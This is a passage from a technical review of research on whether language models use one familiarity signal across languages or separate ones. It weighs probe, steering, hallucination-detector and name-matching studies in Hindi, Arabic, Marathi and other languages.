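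The general argument is also less convincing for unknown names than for known ones. A model can have a concept of a well-known person in its middle layers, on which the English and Hindi spellings converge, but it has no such concept for a stranger. In Claude, the unfamiliar-name features receive input from the name's individual tokens and from a general first-name feature, and a name written in Devanagari has quite different tokens. A model could therefore have one known-entity signal for all languages and still detect unknown names in a way that depends on the script.

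### From a readable signal to abstention

A probe can pick up information that the model does not use, and the Bielik models are an extreme case. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* reports that invented athletes could be identified almost perfectly from the models' internal states, yet the models wrote fluent biographies of them and declined only twice in the whole experiment. Given the same prompts, Gemma 4 12B declined in all five attempts for 24 of 42 invented athletes and 28 of 42 obscure ones, but for only 7 of 42 well-known ones. Models with similar familiarity signals can therefore differ greatly in how often they abstain. Xiao and colleagues found that a hint about false premises improved their models' answers, so those models too were probably not using all the information a probe could detect.

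Steering gives better evidence that a signal affects behaviour. Brzezinka added a single familiarity direction at one layer of Gemma 4 12B. Depending on its sign and strength, the addition raised the model's abstention rate from 24% to 100% on questions about well-known entities or lowered it from 73% to zero on questions about unknown ones. Ferrando and colleagues had also steered Gemma 2 both towards abstaining and towards inventing facts, but they used a separate feature for each. Che and Li's objection to unnaturally strong steering may also apply to Brzezinka's result.

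The evidence for shared features is strongest for grammar. Brinkmann and colleagues found that changing one shared latent was often enough to turn a translation from present to past tense or from singular to plural, and rarely changed anything else. But they had to tune the strength of the change for each concept and language, usually beyond the latent's natural range, and some latents with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the model's output. A familiarity direction could likewise transfer perfectly to Hindi as a probe without affecting whether the model abstains in that language.

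## The case for signals that differ by language

Familiarity detectors trained on English often do little better than chance in other languages. If models used the same familiarity signal in every language, these detectors should work in Hindi without any Hindi examples. Steering should also have much the same effect in both languages. There is far less evidence about steering, but in one small experiment it broke down sooner in Arabic than in English.

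Models may also have separate signals for each language because a familiarity signal is useful only if it predicts whether the model can answer the question, and that can depend on the language. When asked for the capital of Irion County, Texas, a Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly answers Mertzon in English and German, but it answers Albemarle in Hindi and Harbor Beach in Bengali. A signal that marked the county as known in every language would encourage these wrong answers. A model that learned separately what it can answer in each language could avoid them.

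### Detectors trained on English

The Irion County example comes from Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* They translated English questions about the capital, country or official language of a place, roughly 2,500 of each type, into German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They added multiple-choice science and humanities questions from an existing benchmark, which does not cover Urdu. They tested two Mistral models and two Llama models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

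For each answer, Datta and colleagues recorded the model's internal state in the last layer, at the first token of the answer. They then trained a small neural network to predict from that state whether the answer was right. The labels therefore record correctness and only indirectly whether the model knew the name. The measure is again AUROC, this time for ranking right answers above wrong ones, and guessing gives 50%. These are the averages over the four models for questions about capitals, using a detector that reads the output of the attention heads:

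| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the models answered correctly | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| AUROC, detector trained on the same language | 80% | 74% | 70% | 71% | 70% |
| AUROC, detector trained on English | 80% | 62% | 54% | 56% | 52% |
| AUROC, detector trained on all five languages | 78% | 72% | 68% | 71% | 67% |

Detectors trained on the language they are tested in hold up well. Between English and Urdu, the models' accuracy falls by 51 points and the detectors' AUROC by only 10. Datta and colleagues summarise such comparisons for each language $L$ with a ratio:

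$$\text{TPHR}(L) = \log_{10} \frac{|\text{accuracy}_{\text{English}} - \text{accuracy}_L|}{|\text{AUROC}_{\text{English}} - \text{AUROC}_L|}$$

For Urdu this is about 0.7, meaning that accuracy changed roughly five times as much as AUROC. The ratio exaggerates the contrast, though, because guessing gives an AUROC of 50% but an accuracy near zero on open questions. In Urdu, accuracy loses two thirds of its margin over guessing and AUROC loses one third. The contrast nearly disappears on the humanities questions, where guessing gives an accuracy of 25%. On those questions, accuracy loses 59% of its margin between English and Bengali, and AUROC loses 54%.

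Still, every language has a usable signal that English-trained detectors mostly miss, as the language-specific view predicts. In Hindi, the English-trained detectors have an AUROC of 54% on capitals, compared with 70% for detectors trained on Hindi. The gap is widest in Urdu, on official languages, at 52% compared with 86%.

The failed-trigger view does not explain the gap. Irion County is spelled the same in German and English questions, yet on German questions about capitals, detectors trained on English score 12 points below those trained on German. The labels also come from the answers in each language. If a model failed to recognise a county in Devanagari, a shared signal would be weak and the answer would usually be wrong, so a detector that had learned the signal from English would correctly predict a wrong answer.

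Label errors also do not explain why the English-trained and Hindi-trained detectors perform differently on the Hindi test. Datta and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer, which penalises spelling variants. One Hindi answer correctly named Vandalia as the capital of Fayette County, Illinois, but spelled it differently from the reference. For questions about capitals, the rule agreed with a human judge on 90% of English answers but only 80% to 82% of answers in the other languages. These errors would lower scores outside English, but they affect both detectors alike because both are tested on the same Hindi labels.

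### A different signal, or the same signal in a different place

Those who favour a shared signal can reply that it has the same direction in both languages and is merely offset, like the early-layer signals that Xiao and colleagues realigned by mean shifting. An offset cannot change a linear probe's AUROC, but it could change the AUROC of the detector used by Datta and colleagues, which has a hidden layer of 256 units and whose score need not rise steadily in any direction. Suppose that along some direction, wrong answers average 0 and right answers average 2 in English, while in Urdu they average 10 and 12. A linear detector would separate right from wrong answers equally well in both languages. A network trained only on values up to 4 might have learned a score that levels off there. It would then give every Urdu answer the same score, and its AUROC would be 50% although the signal was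 the same.

Datta and colleagues illustrate the failure with a more extreme hypothetical case, where right answers have high values in English and low values in Urdu. An English-trained detector would then rank nearly every pair in Urdu the wrong way round, giving an AUROC close to zero. The measured averages are all above 50%, so the models do not show a reversal this extreme.

The last layer is also a poor place to look for a shared signal, since the probes of Xiao and colleagues transferred less well near the output. At the first token of a Hindi answer, the last layer has to specify a piece of Devanagari text, and an English-trained detector has no such text in its training data. The multiple-choice questions support this explanation, because the model answers them with a letter from A to D in every language. On the science questions, English-trained detectors score 62% in both Hindi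 and Bengali, a little below the 69% and 64% of detectors trained on those languages. Datta and colleagues also tried averaging the internal states over the first ten tokens of the answer. English-trained detectors still transferred poorly, but those states came from the last layer too.

The recovery with pooled training is hard to interpret. A detector trained on all five languages does nearly as well as five separate ones, perhaps because it finds a direction common to all of them. But the internal state usually reveals which language a text is in, so a network with 256 hidden units could equally learn a separate rule for each language. Training on four languages and testing on the fifth would help distinguish these possibilities, but Datta and colleagues trained only on English alone, the target language alone, or all five together.

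### English and Arabic in six models

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) provides a better test because it removes simple offsets between English and Arabic before testing transfer. Alansari and colleagues asked six models 772 questions in both languages from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around popular misconceptions, and GPT-4o judged the answers. The detector used summary measures, such as how much the internal state changes from layer to layer and how probable each generated token was. For the transfer tests, the researchers rescaled every measure separately in each language so that it had the same distribution in both. A difference in the level or spread of a single measure therefore cannot explain a failure to transfer.

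| Model | Arabic answers: detector trained on Arabic | Arabic answers: detector trained on English | English answers: detector trained on English | English answers: detector trained on Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 64.7% | 50.7% | 69.9% | 57.3% |
| SILMA 9B | 78.9% | 43.3% | 70.0% | 43.9% |
| Phi-4-mini | 77.6% | 78.0% | 67.3% | 66.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 79.4% | 63.4% | 71.5% | 66.4% |
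| Qwen2.5 14B | 70.6% | 66.7% | 69.8% | 59.7% |
| Aya 23 8B | 76.0% | 73.4% | 82.9% | 57.3% |

The best evidence for language-specific signals in these studies comes from SILMA, a version of Gemma 2 9B optimised for Arabic. Whichever language its detectors were trained in, they fell below 50% when tested in the other, though with 193 test questions they may not be worse than chance. A detector trained on HalluScore, a separate Arabic benchmark, still reached 74.4% on the Arabic TruthfulQA questions. Translating the questions therefore reduced performance far more than replacing them with different ones in the same language.

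ALLaM, an Arabic–English model, shows a similar failure, but it is not specific to a change of language. The English-trained detector was at chance in Arabic, and the detector trained on HalluScore scored only 44.4% on the Arabic TruthfulQA questions.

In Phi-4-mini, by contrast, the detector trained on English did as well in Arabic as the one trained on Arabic, which is hard to reconcile with separate signals. Aya's results are puzzling because transfer worked well from English to Arabic but poorly from Arabic to English. Xiao and colleagues saw the reverse with Khmer, where probes trained on the low-resource language lost less performance when transferred.

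Alansari and colleagues attribute these differences to training data, arguing that models trained on many languages develop common representations while those optimised for Arabic do not. This is plausible, but six models are too few to establish it. If it is right, whether the signal is shared depends on a model's training data. The experiments also don't test name recognition, because TruthfulQA's questions are mostly about things people commonly get wrong. The judge counted "I don't know" as correct, so the detector may partly be picking up abstention.

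### French, Bengali and Amharic

The results for French, Bengali and Amharic look more favourable to sharing. In *MULTIHALUDET*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) built a detector that combines measurements from across a model's full depth. They tested it with Mistral 7B and Llama 2 7B on two English benchmarks and their translations. With Mistral on the HaluEval benchmark, the AUROC was 98.4% in English, 96.2% in French, 89.1% in Bengali and 78.5% in Amharic. The best earlier method reached 62.3% in Amharic.

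Alvi and colleagues describe the method as transferring across languages without "language-specific fine-tuning", but they do not make clear which languages the detector was trained on. If it learned only from English, 78.5% in Amharic would be strong evidence for a shared signal, since Amharic has its own script and both models were presumably trained on little Amharic text. If it also learned from the Amharic translations, the result would show only that Amharic contains some signal, which the language-specific view also predicts.

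Each model also read a question with a ready-made answer instead of writing its own, and the detector had to judge whether that answer was false. On TriviaQA, the other benchmark, the correct answers came from the dataset and the wrong ones from Gemma 2 2B. A detector could do well there partly by learning the style of Gemma's answers, and translation might well preserve some of that style.

### Features that belong to one language

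Models contain some features specific to one language. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, searched the roughly two million SAE latents of Llama 3.2 1B using text in 15 languages. They looked for latents that fired on more than 10% of a language's tokens and in at least 98% of its examples, but fired well under half as often in every other language. They found 540, mostly in the middle and late layers. Latents shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers.

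These latents also affect the model's output. When Andrylie and colleagues suppressed a language's latents, the model became worse at predicting text in that language, with relatively little effect on others. When they strengthened those latents without a prompt, the model's output could shift to that language. Counting which latents fired identified a text's language about as well as fastText, a standard tool for the task.

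This is good evidence that models use partly separate machinery to produce Hindi and English, but those who favour a shared signal already expect that separation in the late layers. The separation also helps explain why detectors that use the last layer transfer badly across languages.

The search could hardly have found a Hindi known-entity feature even if one existed. Famous names make up a small share of any ordinary text, so a feature that recognises them would fire far too rarely to qualify. Ferrando and colleagues required their familiarity latents to fire on no more than 2% of random tokens, so on the same text no latent could pass both tests. The more relevant experiment would be to calculate their separation score on known and unknown names in Hindi, then check whether the top latents are the same ones that score highest in English.

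### Steering in English and Arabic

Apart from the work on Polish, there appears to be only one test of entity-recognition features outside English. It is an informal experiment on the base version of Gemma 2 2B, posted online without peer review. The experimenter used transcoders, which are dictionaries of features similar to the one Lindsey and colleagues used for Claude.

Gemma completed the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" with a probability of 72.8%. For Michael Batkin, the invented name from the Claude study, "golf" was the most likely completion, at 12.1%, and "basketball" had a probability of 3.4%. The experimenter identified 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin, then boosted them in the Batkin prompt at several strengths. The experimenter did the same with an Arabic version, tracking the word for "ball", which was the most likely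 continuation for Jordan in Arabic.

| Strength of the boost | "Basketball" for the invented name in English | "Ball" for the invented name in Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 18.7% |
| 1× | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| 2× | 12.5% | 5.2% |
| 3× | not reported | 0.7% |
| 5× | 1.6% | not reported |

In English, doubling the strength of the features made "basketball" the most likely continuation for a player who does not exist. In Arabic, doubling it made "against" the most likely continuation, and tripling it produced "gegen", the German word for "against". If steering used the same mechanism in both languages, it should not break down at a much lower strength in Arabic.

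But the comparison uses just five pairs of known and unknown names in English and three in Arabic, and the early breakdown appeared for only one pair. Doubling the Eiffel Tower's Arabic features did not cause a breakdown. Barack Obama's Arabic features changed the most likely continuation of a sentence about an invented president to "the States", as in "the United States", and doubling them changed it to "ministers". The working range therefore seems to depend on the name at least as much as on the language.

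It is also doubtful that the boosted features represent familiarity. They include every feature active for Jordan but not for Batkin, and some of these surely represent basketball itself. Strengthening those would make the word "basketball" likelier whether or not the model treated the name as known. Ferrando and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing latents that worked for all four of their entity types. A simple control would be to boost Albert Einstein's features in the Batkin prompt. If they carry familiarity, Gemma should become more confident about some sport, but not about basketball in particular.

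The Arabic half also has problems. The invented player is Michael Batkin in English but Muhammad Batkin in Arabic. Subtracting one prompt from the other therefore removes the features for "Michael" in English, but in Arabic the "Michael" features remain and are boosted with the rest. The tracked word is also ambiguous, because the Arabic names for football, basketball and handball all begin with "ball", so the rise from 18.7% to 28.0% could be a move towards football. The features may also describe Arabic less well, because Andrylie and colleagues note that the SAEs released for Gemma 2 learned mainly from English text, and the same is probably true of the transcoders.

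The experimenter looked for a general familiarity signal and found 106 features that were active for Jordan, Obama and Einstein but not for the invented names. Removing them lowered the probability of the right answer by 1.8%, while removing 535 random features lowered it by 7.0%. The experimenter concluded that the 106 were not specific to recognising entities. But the random set was about five times as large, and per feature the 106 had slightly more effect, so this control is not a good reason to dismiss them.

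A control matched for the number of features removed casts more doubt on the experiment as a whole. Removing all 4,697 Jordan features cut the probability of "basketball" by 30 points, and removing 4,697 random features cut it by about 29. Interventions of this size disrupt Gemma whatever the features represent. The collapse in Arabic may show only that Gemma's predictions are easier to disrupt in that language.

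The experimenter boosted Jordan's English features in the Arabic prompt about Jordan, where "ball" stayed in first place but fell from 42.6% to 30.4%. Gemma already recognised Jordan in that prompt, so the test could not show whether the English features can supply familiarity that is missing. The most useful test would have been to boost them in the Arabic prompt about Batkin.

### Familiar names and correct answers

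In the experiment, Gemma placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris with a probability of 47.1% in English, but its first choice in Arabic was Dubai, at 31.9%. The Arabic figure is well above the 8.8% that Gemma gave its first choice for an invented tower. Boosting the Eiffel Tower's Arabic features in the sentence about the invented tower raised Dubai's probability from 2.8% to 7.5%, but Dubai did not become the most likely answer.

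Gemma therefore seems to treat the Arabic name as one it knows while getting a basic fact about it wrong, much as Claude did with Andrej Karpathy. A model can also be right about a place it has never encountered, by guessing that people there speak Spanish because the name is Spanish. Familiarity, meaning whether the model can recall facts about a name, is thus different from whether a particular answer is true.

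All three detector studies measure correctness, and a correctness detector can perform worse in another language even if the model represents familiarity identically in both. Suppose a model recognises the same 50 out of 100 names in English and Hindi. It guesses when asked about the other 50, and is right 20% of the time in both languages. For the names it recognises, it is right 90% of the time in English but only 50% in Hindi, where it retrieves the wrong fact more often. A detector that perfectly identified which names the model recognises, and used no other information, would have an AUROC of 85% as a test of correctness in English and 66% in Hindi.

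This can explain why detection is harder in Hindi, but not why training on Hindi helps so much. In the example, a Hindi-trained detector that relied on familiarity would also be limited to 66%. The Hindi-trained detectors of Datta and colleagues scored 16 points higher on capitals than the English-trained ones, so they must be using something that the English-trained ones don't. It could be a separate Hindi familiarity signal, or something unrelated to familiarity, such as how certain the model is of the first Devanagari letters of its answer.

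## The case that the signal is shared but names in another script fail to trigger it

A model may also fail on a Hindi question because it does not recognise the name in it. On the failed-trigger view, the model stores a single set of facts about Michael Jordan, but the Devanagari spelling of his name may not activate them, so the shared familiarity signal stays off.

If this is right, changing the script should reduce accuracy more than changing the language, because languages that share a script usually spell names alike. Restoring the familiar spelling should also recover much of the lost accuracy, even if the rest of the question stays in Hindi. Three recent studies test these predictions by measuring whether models answer correctly. They do not look for a familiarity signal, so they can show that names go unrecognised but not what happens to the signal in those cases.

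### Script against language

Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, tested five models that write out a chain of thought before they answer. The questions came from ECLeKTic and MultiLoKo, two benchmarks of facts that are well documented in one language and scarcely mentioned in others. Each question has a source language, where the fact is documented, and the benchmarks also contain translations. The researchers fitted a linear regression to the results:

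$$\text{correct} \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{reading} + \beta_2\,\text{same script} + \beta_3\,\text{same family} + \beta_4\,\text{same language} + \text{model} + \text{source}$$

The left side is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. "Reading" is the model's accuracy on a reading-comprehension test that is in the language of the question and requires no outside knowledge. Each "same" term is 1 if the source language and the language of the question match in that respect. The last two terms adjust for some models being stronger and some sets of questions being easier.

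The regression coefficient for a shared script was 0.121 on ECLeKTic and 0.133 on MultiLoKo. For a fact documented in Spanish, the regression predicts that a model with equal reading ability in Indonesian and Hindi will be right about 12 or 13 percentage points more often in Indonesian, which uses Latin letters, than in Hindi. Once script was in the regression, neither a shared language family nor asking in the source language made a statistically significant difference. Reading ability did matter, with a coefficient close to 1, so a model that scores 10 points lower on reading in a language should score roughly 10 points lower on these questions in that language.

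Bandarkar and colleagues conclude that the language barrier is mainly a script barrier, but their evidence is mostly about the Latin alphabet. Seven of ECLeKTic's twelve languages use it. The other five are Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Hindi and Hebrew, which all use different scripts, except that Japanese includes Chinese characters. In MultiLoKo, every translation is into or out of English. So when two languages in these data share a script, it is nearly always Latin. The regression therefore cannot separate a general benefit of sharing a script from something specific to Latin-script languages, such as how often they appear alongside English on the web. Hindi and Marathi, which both use Devanagari, would make a useful comparison.

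A rare name may also have no standard spelling in another script, as the researchers acknowledge, so some translated questions may be ambiguous to any reader. This ambiguity would lower accuracy across scripts even for a model that recognised every name it had seen.

### Restoring the original name

In a second experiment, Bandarkar and colleagues gave the models the original name. Gemini 3 Pro picked out the key entity in each question as the source language spells it. The researchers then wrote the opening of the model's chain of thought, a sentence announcing the entity in its source language, and ended it with that name. A control used the same opening without the name. These are the results on ECLeKTic:

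| Model | Different script, control | Different script, with name | Same script, control | Same script, with name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 19.3% | 20.7% | 24.8% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 26.1% | 28.6% | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 22.6% | 24.7% | 30.1% | 31.2% |

On average, the name added 2.1 points when the scripts differed and 0.5 points when they matched. The failed-trigger view predicts this pattern, but the effect is small. With the control opening, the models did about 6.5 points worse when the scripts differed than when they matched. The name reduced this gap to 5 points, so about three quarters of it remains unexplained.

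A simpler substitution had a much larger effect. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) kept each ECLeKTic question in the target language but replaced the translated name with the source-language one. In Gemini 2.0 models, this recovered 60% to 70% of the accuracy lost to translation, and the remaining loss was not statistically significant.

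The two figures are not directly comparable. Piratla and colleagues measured the drop from the source language to all the others, whereas the table compares questions across scripts with questions within a single script. In the chain-of-thought experiment, the translated name also stayed in the question, and the models may often have inferred the original name without help. Even so, a gain of 60% to 70% is hard to explain if the main problem is understanding the rest of the sentence.

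Both experiments give the model more than a name it can recognise. A Hebrew name in a German question strongly suggests that the answer has something to do with Israel. The original name also corrects bad translations. One ECLeKTic question asks about a festival called Rock Basement, and Piratla and colleagues found that the name in the Chinese version translated back into English as "Rock Cellar". Supplying "Rock Basement" fixed the model's wrong answers, so the translation error had caused them. Bandarkar and colleagues argue that ambiguous spellings cannot explain their gains, because they compared the same question with and without the name. But the original name should help most where the translation is worst, and in those cases the question is at fault rather than the model.

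Bandarkar and colleagues also tried to teach models to recover the original names on their own. They had Gemini write questions and chains of thought that work through what a translated name might originally have been. One chain considers that "Dzeelda" in a Hungarian question might be a phonetic misspelling and concludes that it refers to the video game *Zelda*. They rewrote these chains in each model's style and fine-tuned GPT-OSS-120B on 599 and Qwen3-30B on 387. They checked only some of the answers for accuracy, because they wanted to teach a habit of reasoning rather than facts.

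After training, both models began by considering possible transliterations, and their accuracy rose modestly, mostly on cross-script questions and in low-resource languages. Qwen's overall accuracy on ECLeKTic rose from 18.1% to 18.9%. If the training added no relevant facts, the models must already have stored some answers that they had failed to retrieve. However, there was no control fine-tuned on equally careful reasoning that never mentions transliteration, and such training might also have raised accuracy.

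### Unrecognised names or noisier answers

Piratla and colleagues see the name substitution as a side result. Their main claim is that models mostly have the right answer in every language but give it less consistently outside the source language. They describe a model's choice among possible answers as

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\alpha z_k}}{\sum_i e^{\alpha z_i}}$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability of answer $k$, $z_k$ is the model's score for that answer, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the scores affect the probabilities. An unbiased error in the target language lowers $\alpha$ but leaves the scores the same as in the source language, while a biased error changes the scores so that a different answer comes first.

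Suppose that in Hindi a model gives the right answer 80% of the time and each of two wrong answers 10% of the time. Halving $\alpha$ lowers the probability of the right answer to 59% and raises that of each wrong one to 21%. A single reply is then wrong about twice as often, but the most common reply over many attempts is still right. If the error were biased toward a wrong answer, repeated attempts would only make that answer more certain.

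The researchers therefore sampled ten answers to each question from five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Combining more answers brought the results in the source and target languages closer together. They estimate that the error is unbiased for about 90% of ECLeKTic questions. On questions that ask for a year, combining ten answers left no statistically significant difference in accuracy between the source and target languages in three of four models. A model's answers also matched across languages more often when it was confident in the source language, as the formula predicts if the preferences are the same.

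This counts against the simplest failed-trigger account. A model that did not recognise a name at all would have to guess, and there is no particular reason to expect its guesses to centre on the right answer. But the 90% figure is not decisive, because it covers all questions, including those the model answers equally well in every language. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 59.9% of the time in the source language and 49.0% in the others. Biased errors on the remaining 10% of questions could account for nearly all of that difference.

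The questions about years are better evidence, though an average can also mislead there. The Indian organisation Kreeda Bharti dates from 1992. At the default setting, Gemini's answers averaged 1991.7 with a spread of about 8 years, but with random sampling switched off it answered 1986 every time. Piratla and colleagues attribute the 1986 answer to a distortion caused by switching sampling off. A model that guessed only that the name belonged to a modern Indian organisation might also produce years around 1990.

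Noise and failed recognition could be the same problem. A spelling that only weakly activates the stored entity would make the right answer more likely but not certain, so the replies would vary. Piratla and colleagues call entities a hot spot of the gap but do not settle what causes the noise. They also found little relation between the number of languages that mention an entity online and the number in which models answer correctly, so a model can apparently recognise some spellings it has never seen.

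The effect of one of their remedies fits either explanation. They added translations of the question in up to five other languages, none in the script of the source. With five translations, the gap between source and target accuracy in Gemini 2.5 Flash shrank from 11 points to 3. They interpret the extra translations as averaging out noise. But each translation also gives the model another spelling of the name, and one familiar spelling might be enough to trigger recognition.

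If a familiarity signal were weakened in the same way, only some known names would exceed the threshold for answering, so a model could answer inconsistently in Hindi without having lost any knowledge.

### The same two names in two scripts

Translated questions always leave some doubt about whether the name was spelled correctly. Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, reduced this problem by using names with attested spellings in both Devanagari and Latin letters. They collected 601 pairs from Wikidata, each linking a person's usual name to an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname, and checked every pair by hand. An earlier version sometimes paired different names across scripts, such as "Pepe" in Latin letters with the footballer's full name in Devanagari.

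One person in the study is the novelist George Eliot, whose real name was Mary Anne Evans. The model reads both names and a question such as "Do [a] and [b] refer to the same person?", then chooses between A and B. There are three wordings, and each appears twice, once with A for yes and once with B, so that a habit of choosing A earns no credit. The researchers read the model's scores for the two letters and compute a margin:

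$$m = z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}}$$

The model's answer is yes when $m$ is above zero. Each same-person pair has a corresponding different-person pair, in which the two people nearly always share an occupation. For example, Lady Gaga is paired with Reese Witherspoon.

The names can both be in Devanagari, both in Latin letters, or one in each. Here is how often Qwen2.5-7B correctly said yes to same-person pairs:

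| Language of the question | Both Devanagari | Devanagari, then Latin | Latin, then Devanagari | Both Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marathi | 8.5% | 29.4% | 35.0% | 35.1% |
| Hindi | 16.4% | 45.2% | 52.2% | 41.1% |
| English | 28.2% | 61.3% | 66.0% | 56.3% |

Qwen correctly answered no to at least 98.6% of different-person pairs in every condition, so nearly all of its errors were failures to link two names for the same person. When asked in Marathi about the 171 pairs that include a name Wikidata lists as a birth name, it answered yes to 4.3% with the names in Devanagari and 43.0% with the names in Latin letters.

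The question language was the same across each row, so the drop from 35.1% to 8.5% must come from the names. This fits the failed-trigger view well, but the mixed pairs fit it less well. In Hindi and English, Qwen accepted more pairs with the second name in Devanagari than with both in Latin letters, which could not happen if Devanagari only made names harder to recognise. Its ranking of same-person above different-person pairs did not improve, so mixing scripts must have made it generally more likely to answer yes.

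Qwen separates matching from non-matching pairs less well in Devanagari than in Latin letters, and its threshold for answering yes is also higher. In Marathi, the signal-detection formulas give a $d'$ of 1.5 for pairs in Devanagari and 2.4 for pairs in Latin letters, while $c$ falls from 2.1 to 1.6. The change in $d'$ is uncertain because Qwen makes so few false matches, but AUROC also rises by 0.037 when both names are in Latin letters.

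Gopal and colleagues repeated the test with 374 of the same pairs in Malayalam, a language from a different family with its own script. Qwen accepted only 5.3% of same-person pairs when both names were in Malayalam script, compared with 48.8% in Latin letters. It still ranked the Malayalam-script pairs well, with an AUROC of 0.925, but almost all the margins were below zero. A machine produced most of the Malayalam spellings, although a Malayalam speaker checked every one, so this test relies less on spellings that people are known to use than the first did.

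Other models made different errors. Gemma 2 2B tended to answer yes. In Marathi, it accepted 91.8% of same-person pairs in Devanagari but rejected only 25.2% of different-person pairs. Its $d'$ was still higher with Latin names in all three question languages. Llama 3.1 8B often chose the same letter in Marathi and Hindi, which makes those results unusable. In English, it also did better with Latin names.

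Training on Indian languages may help a great deal. When questioned in English, Mistral-Small 24B accepted 27.7% of same-person pairs in Devanagari and 68.1% in Latin letters. Sarvam-M, a related model adapted to Indian languages, accepted 82.7% and 87.6%, and it rejected 97.2% of different-person pairs in both scripts. The two models derive from different versions of Mistral-Small, so the adaptation may not explain the whole difference.

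### Tokens and spelling

The most obvious possible cause is the tokenizer. Qwen splits a Devanagari name into 16.5 tokens on average and its Latin counterpart into 5.7, so it has to combine more fragments before it can recognise the Devanagari name. Gopal and colleagues tested this by giving Qwen each Devanagari name on its own and checking whether its internal state was closer to its state for the matching Latin name than to its states for 600 others. At layer 8, it was closer for 41% of names with at most 10 tokens but only 17% of names with more than 20.

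However, fragmentation explains little of the gap in identity judgments. The increase in a name's token count from Latin letters to Devanagari correlated only weakly (0.15) with how much the pair gained from Latin letters. Gemma and Llama also did worse in Devanagari, even though they split the same Devanagari names into 9.3 and 10.1 tokens, not much more than half as many as Qwen. Surface features such as token counts barely predicted which pairs Qwen would get right in Latin letters but wrong in Devanagari.

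A better test is to shorten the token sequence and see whether the model improves. The researchers converted the Devanagari names into Latin letters with five automatic schemes, which cut the average to between 7.7 and 10.4 tokens. They scored the results by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on same-person and different-person pairs, so that always saying no earns 50%:

| Names given to Qwen | Marathi questions | English questions |
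|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | 53.7% | 66.7% |
| Automatic romanisation | 52.3–54.8% | 55.0–57.9% |
| Attested Latin spelling | 70.6% | 78.1% |

Automatic romanisation did not help in Marathi and did considerable harm in English, because it rarely produces the usual Latin spelling. Only 0.8% to 4.5% of the automatic versions matched that spelling exactly. George Eliot, for example, becomes "jorja iliyata". The schemes write out the vowel that Devanagari consonants carry, which speakers often leave silent. Even near misses such as "Imdira gamdhi", which differs from "Indira Gandhi" by two letters, did far worse than the correct spelling.

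This resembles the case of "Michael Joordan", the misspelling that activated the unknown-entity feature in Gemma. Both names were misspelled in the right alphabet. The model seems to recognize a name only when it has often seen that spelling, and a change of script is just the most common way to lose a familiar spelling. Gopal and colleagues did not test reasonable but unusual Latin spellings, such as "Jorj Eliot", which would help separate the effect of errors from the effect of unfamiliarity.

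Adding the usual Latin form in brackets after each Devanagari name helped. In Marathi, it raised the share of accepted same-person pairs in a held-out set from 6.5% to 21.9%, still below the 34.0% for Latin names alone. It has little practical value as a remedy, since anyone who knows the Latin spelling could use that alone.

### Information that does not reach the answer

Gopal and colleagues next asked whether Qwen's internal states distinguish same-person pairs in Devanagari even when its answers do not. They trained probes only on pairs in Latin letters, then tested them on Devanagari pairs. In Marathi, a probe at the second name reached a balanced accuracy of 93.3%, compared with 52.5% for Qwen's answers. A probe at the question mark identified 78.9% of the same-person pairs that Qwen had rejected.

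The probe transfers well between scripts, but it is not clear that it detects knowledge about people. Most same-person pairs are longer and shorter versions of one name, which look alike in any script. A classifier that used only the similarity between the two Devanagari strings also reached 93.3%. When the researchers chose different-person pairs with more similar names, the string classifier fell to 79.6%, but a probe at the question mark still reached 90.8%. The model's states therefore contain information that those simple measures of spelling do not capture.

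The probe did poorly on pairs like George Eliot and Mary Anne Evans, which can't be matched without knowing that both names refer to the same person. Only 18 of the 120 held-out same-person pairs had Devanagari spellings with little in common. The probe identified 39% of these, and the string classifier identified 22%. For most such pairs, there was therefore no sign that Qwen had a link between the names that it was failing to use. The high overall figures mainly reflect the easier pairs, whose spellings are clearly similar, though Qwen somehow fails to use that similarity.

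For those pairs, much of the failure comes from the threshold. The researchers added one constant to every margin, choosing its value on separate data. Balanced accuracy in Marathi rose from 52.5% to 87.9%, which recovers 87% of the distance between Qwen's answers and the probe:

$$\frac{87.9 - 52.5}{93.3 - 52.5} \approx 0.87$$

After the correction, Qwen accepted 81% of same-person pairs, up from 6%, and wrongly accepted 5% of different-person pairs, up from 1%. The correction is a constant, which cannot add information about any pair, so the evidence must already have reached the output. This counts against the failed-trigger view, because if Qwen could not tell who the Devanagari names referred to, moving the threshold would have helped only to the extent that the spellings were similar. But most of the pairs have similar spellings, so that similarity may explain much of the improvement.

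### Changing the state at the second name

Patching experiments can show where in the model the script has its effect. Gopal and colleagues took pairs that Qwen rejected in Devanagari but accepted when at least one name was in Latin letters. They copied the internal state at one position from the successful run into the failing one and measured the change in the margin. For the held-out pairs, averaged over layers 10 to 18, the results were as follows:

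| State copied from the successful run | Marathi (12 pairs) | Hindi (15 pairs) | English (24 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the first name | +0.12 | −0.03 | +0.27 |
| At the second name | +2.66 | +3.16 | +2.85 |
| At the question mark | +0.61 | +0.33 | +0.79 |

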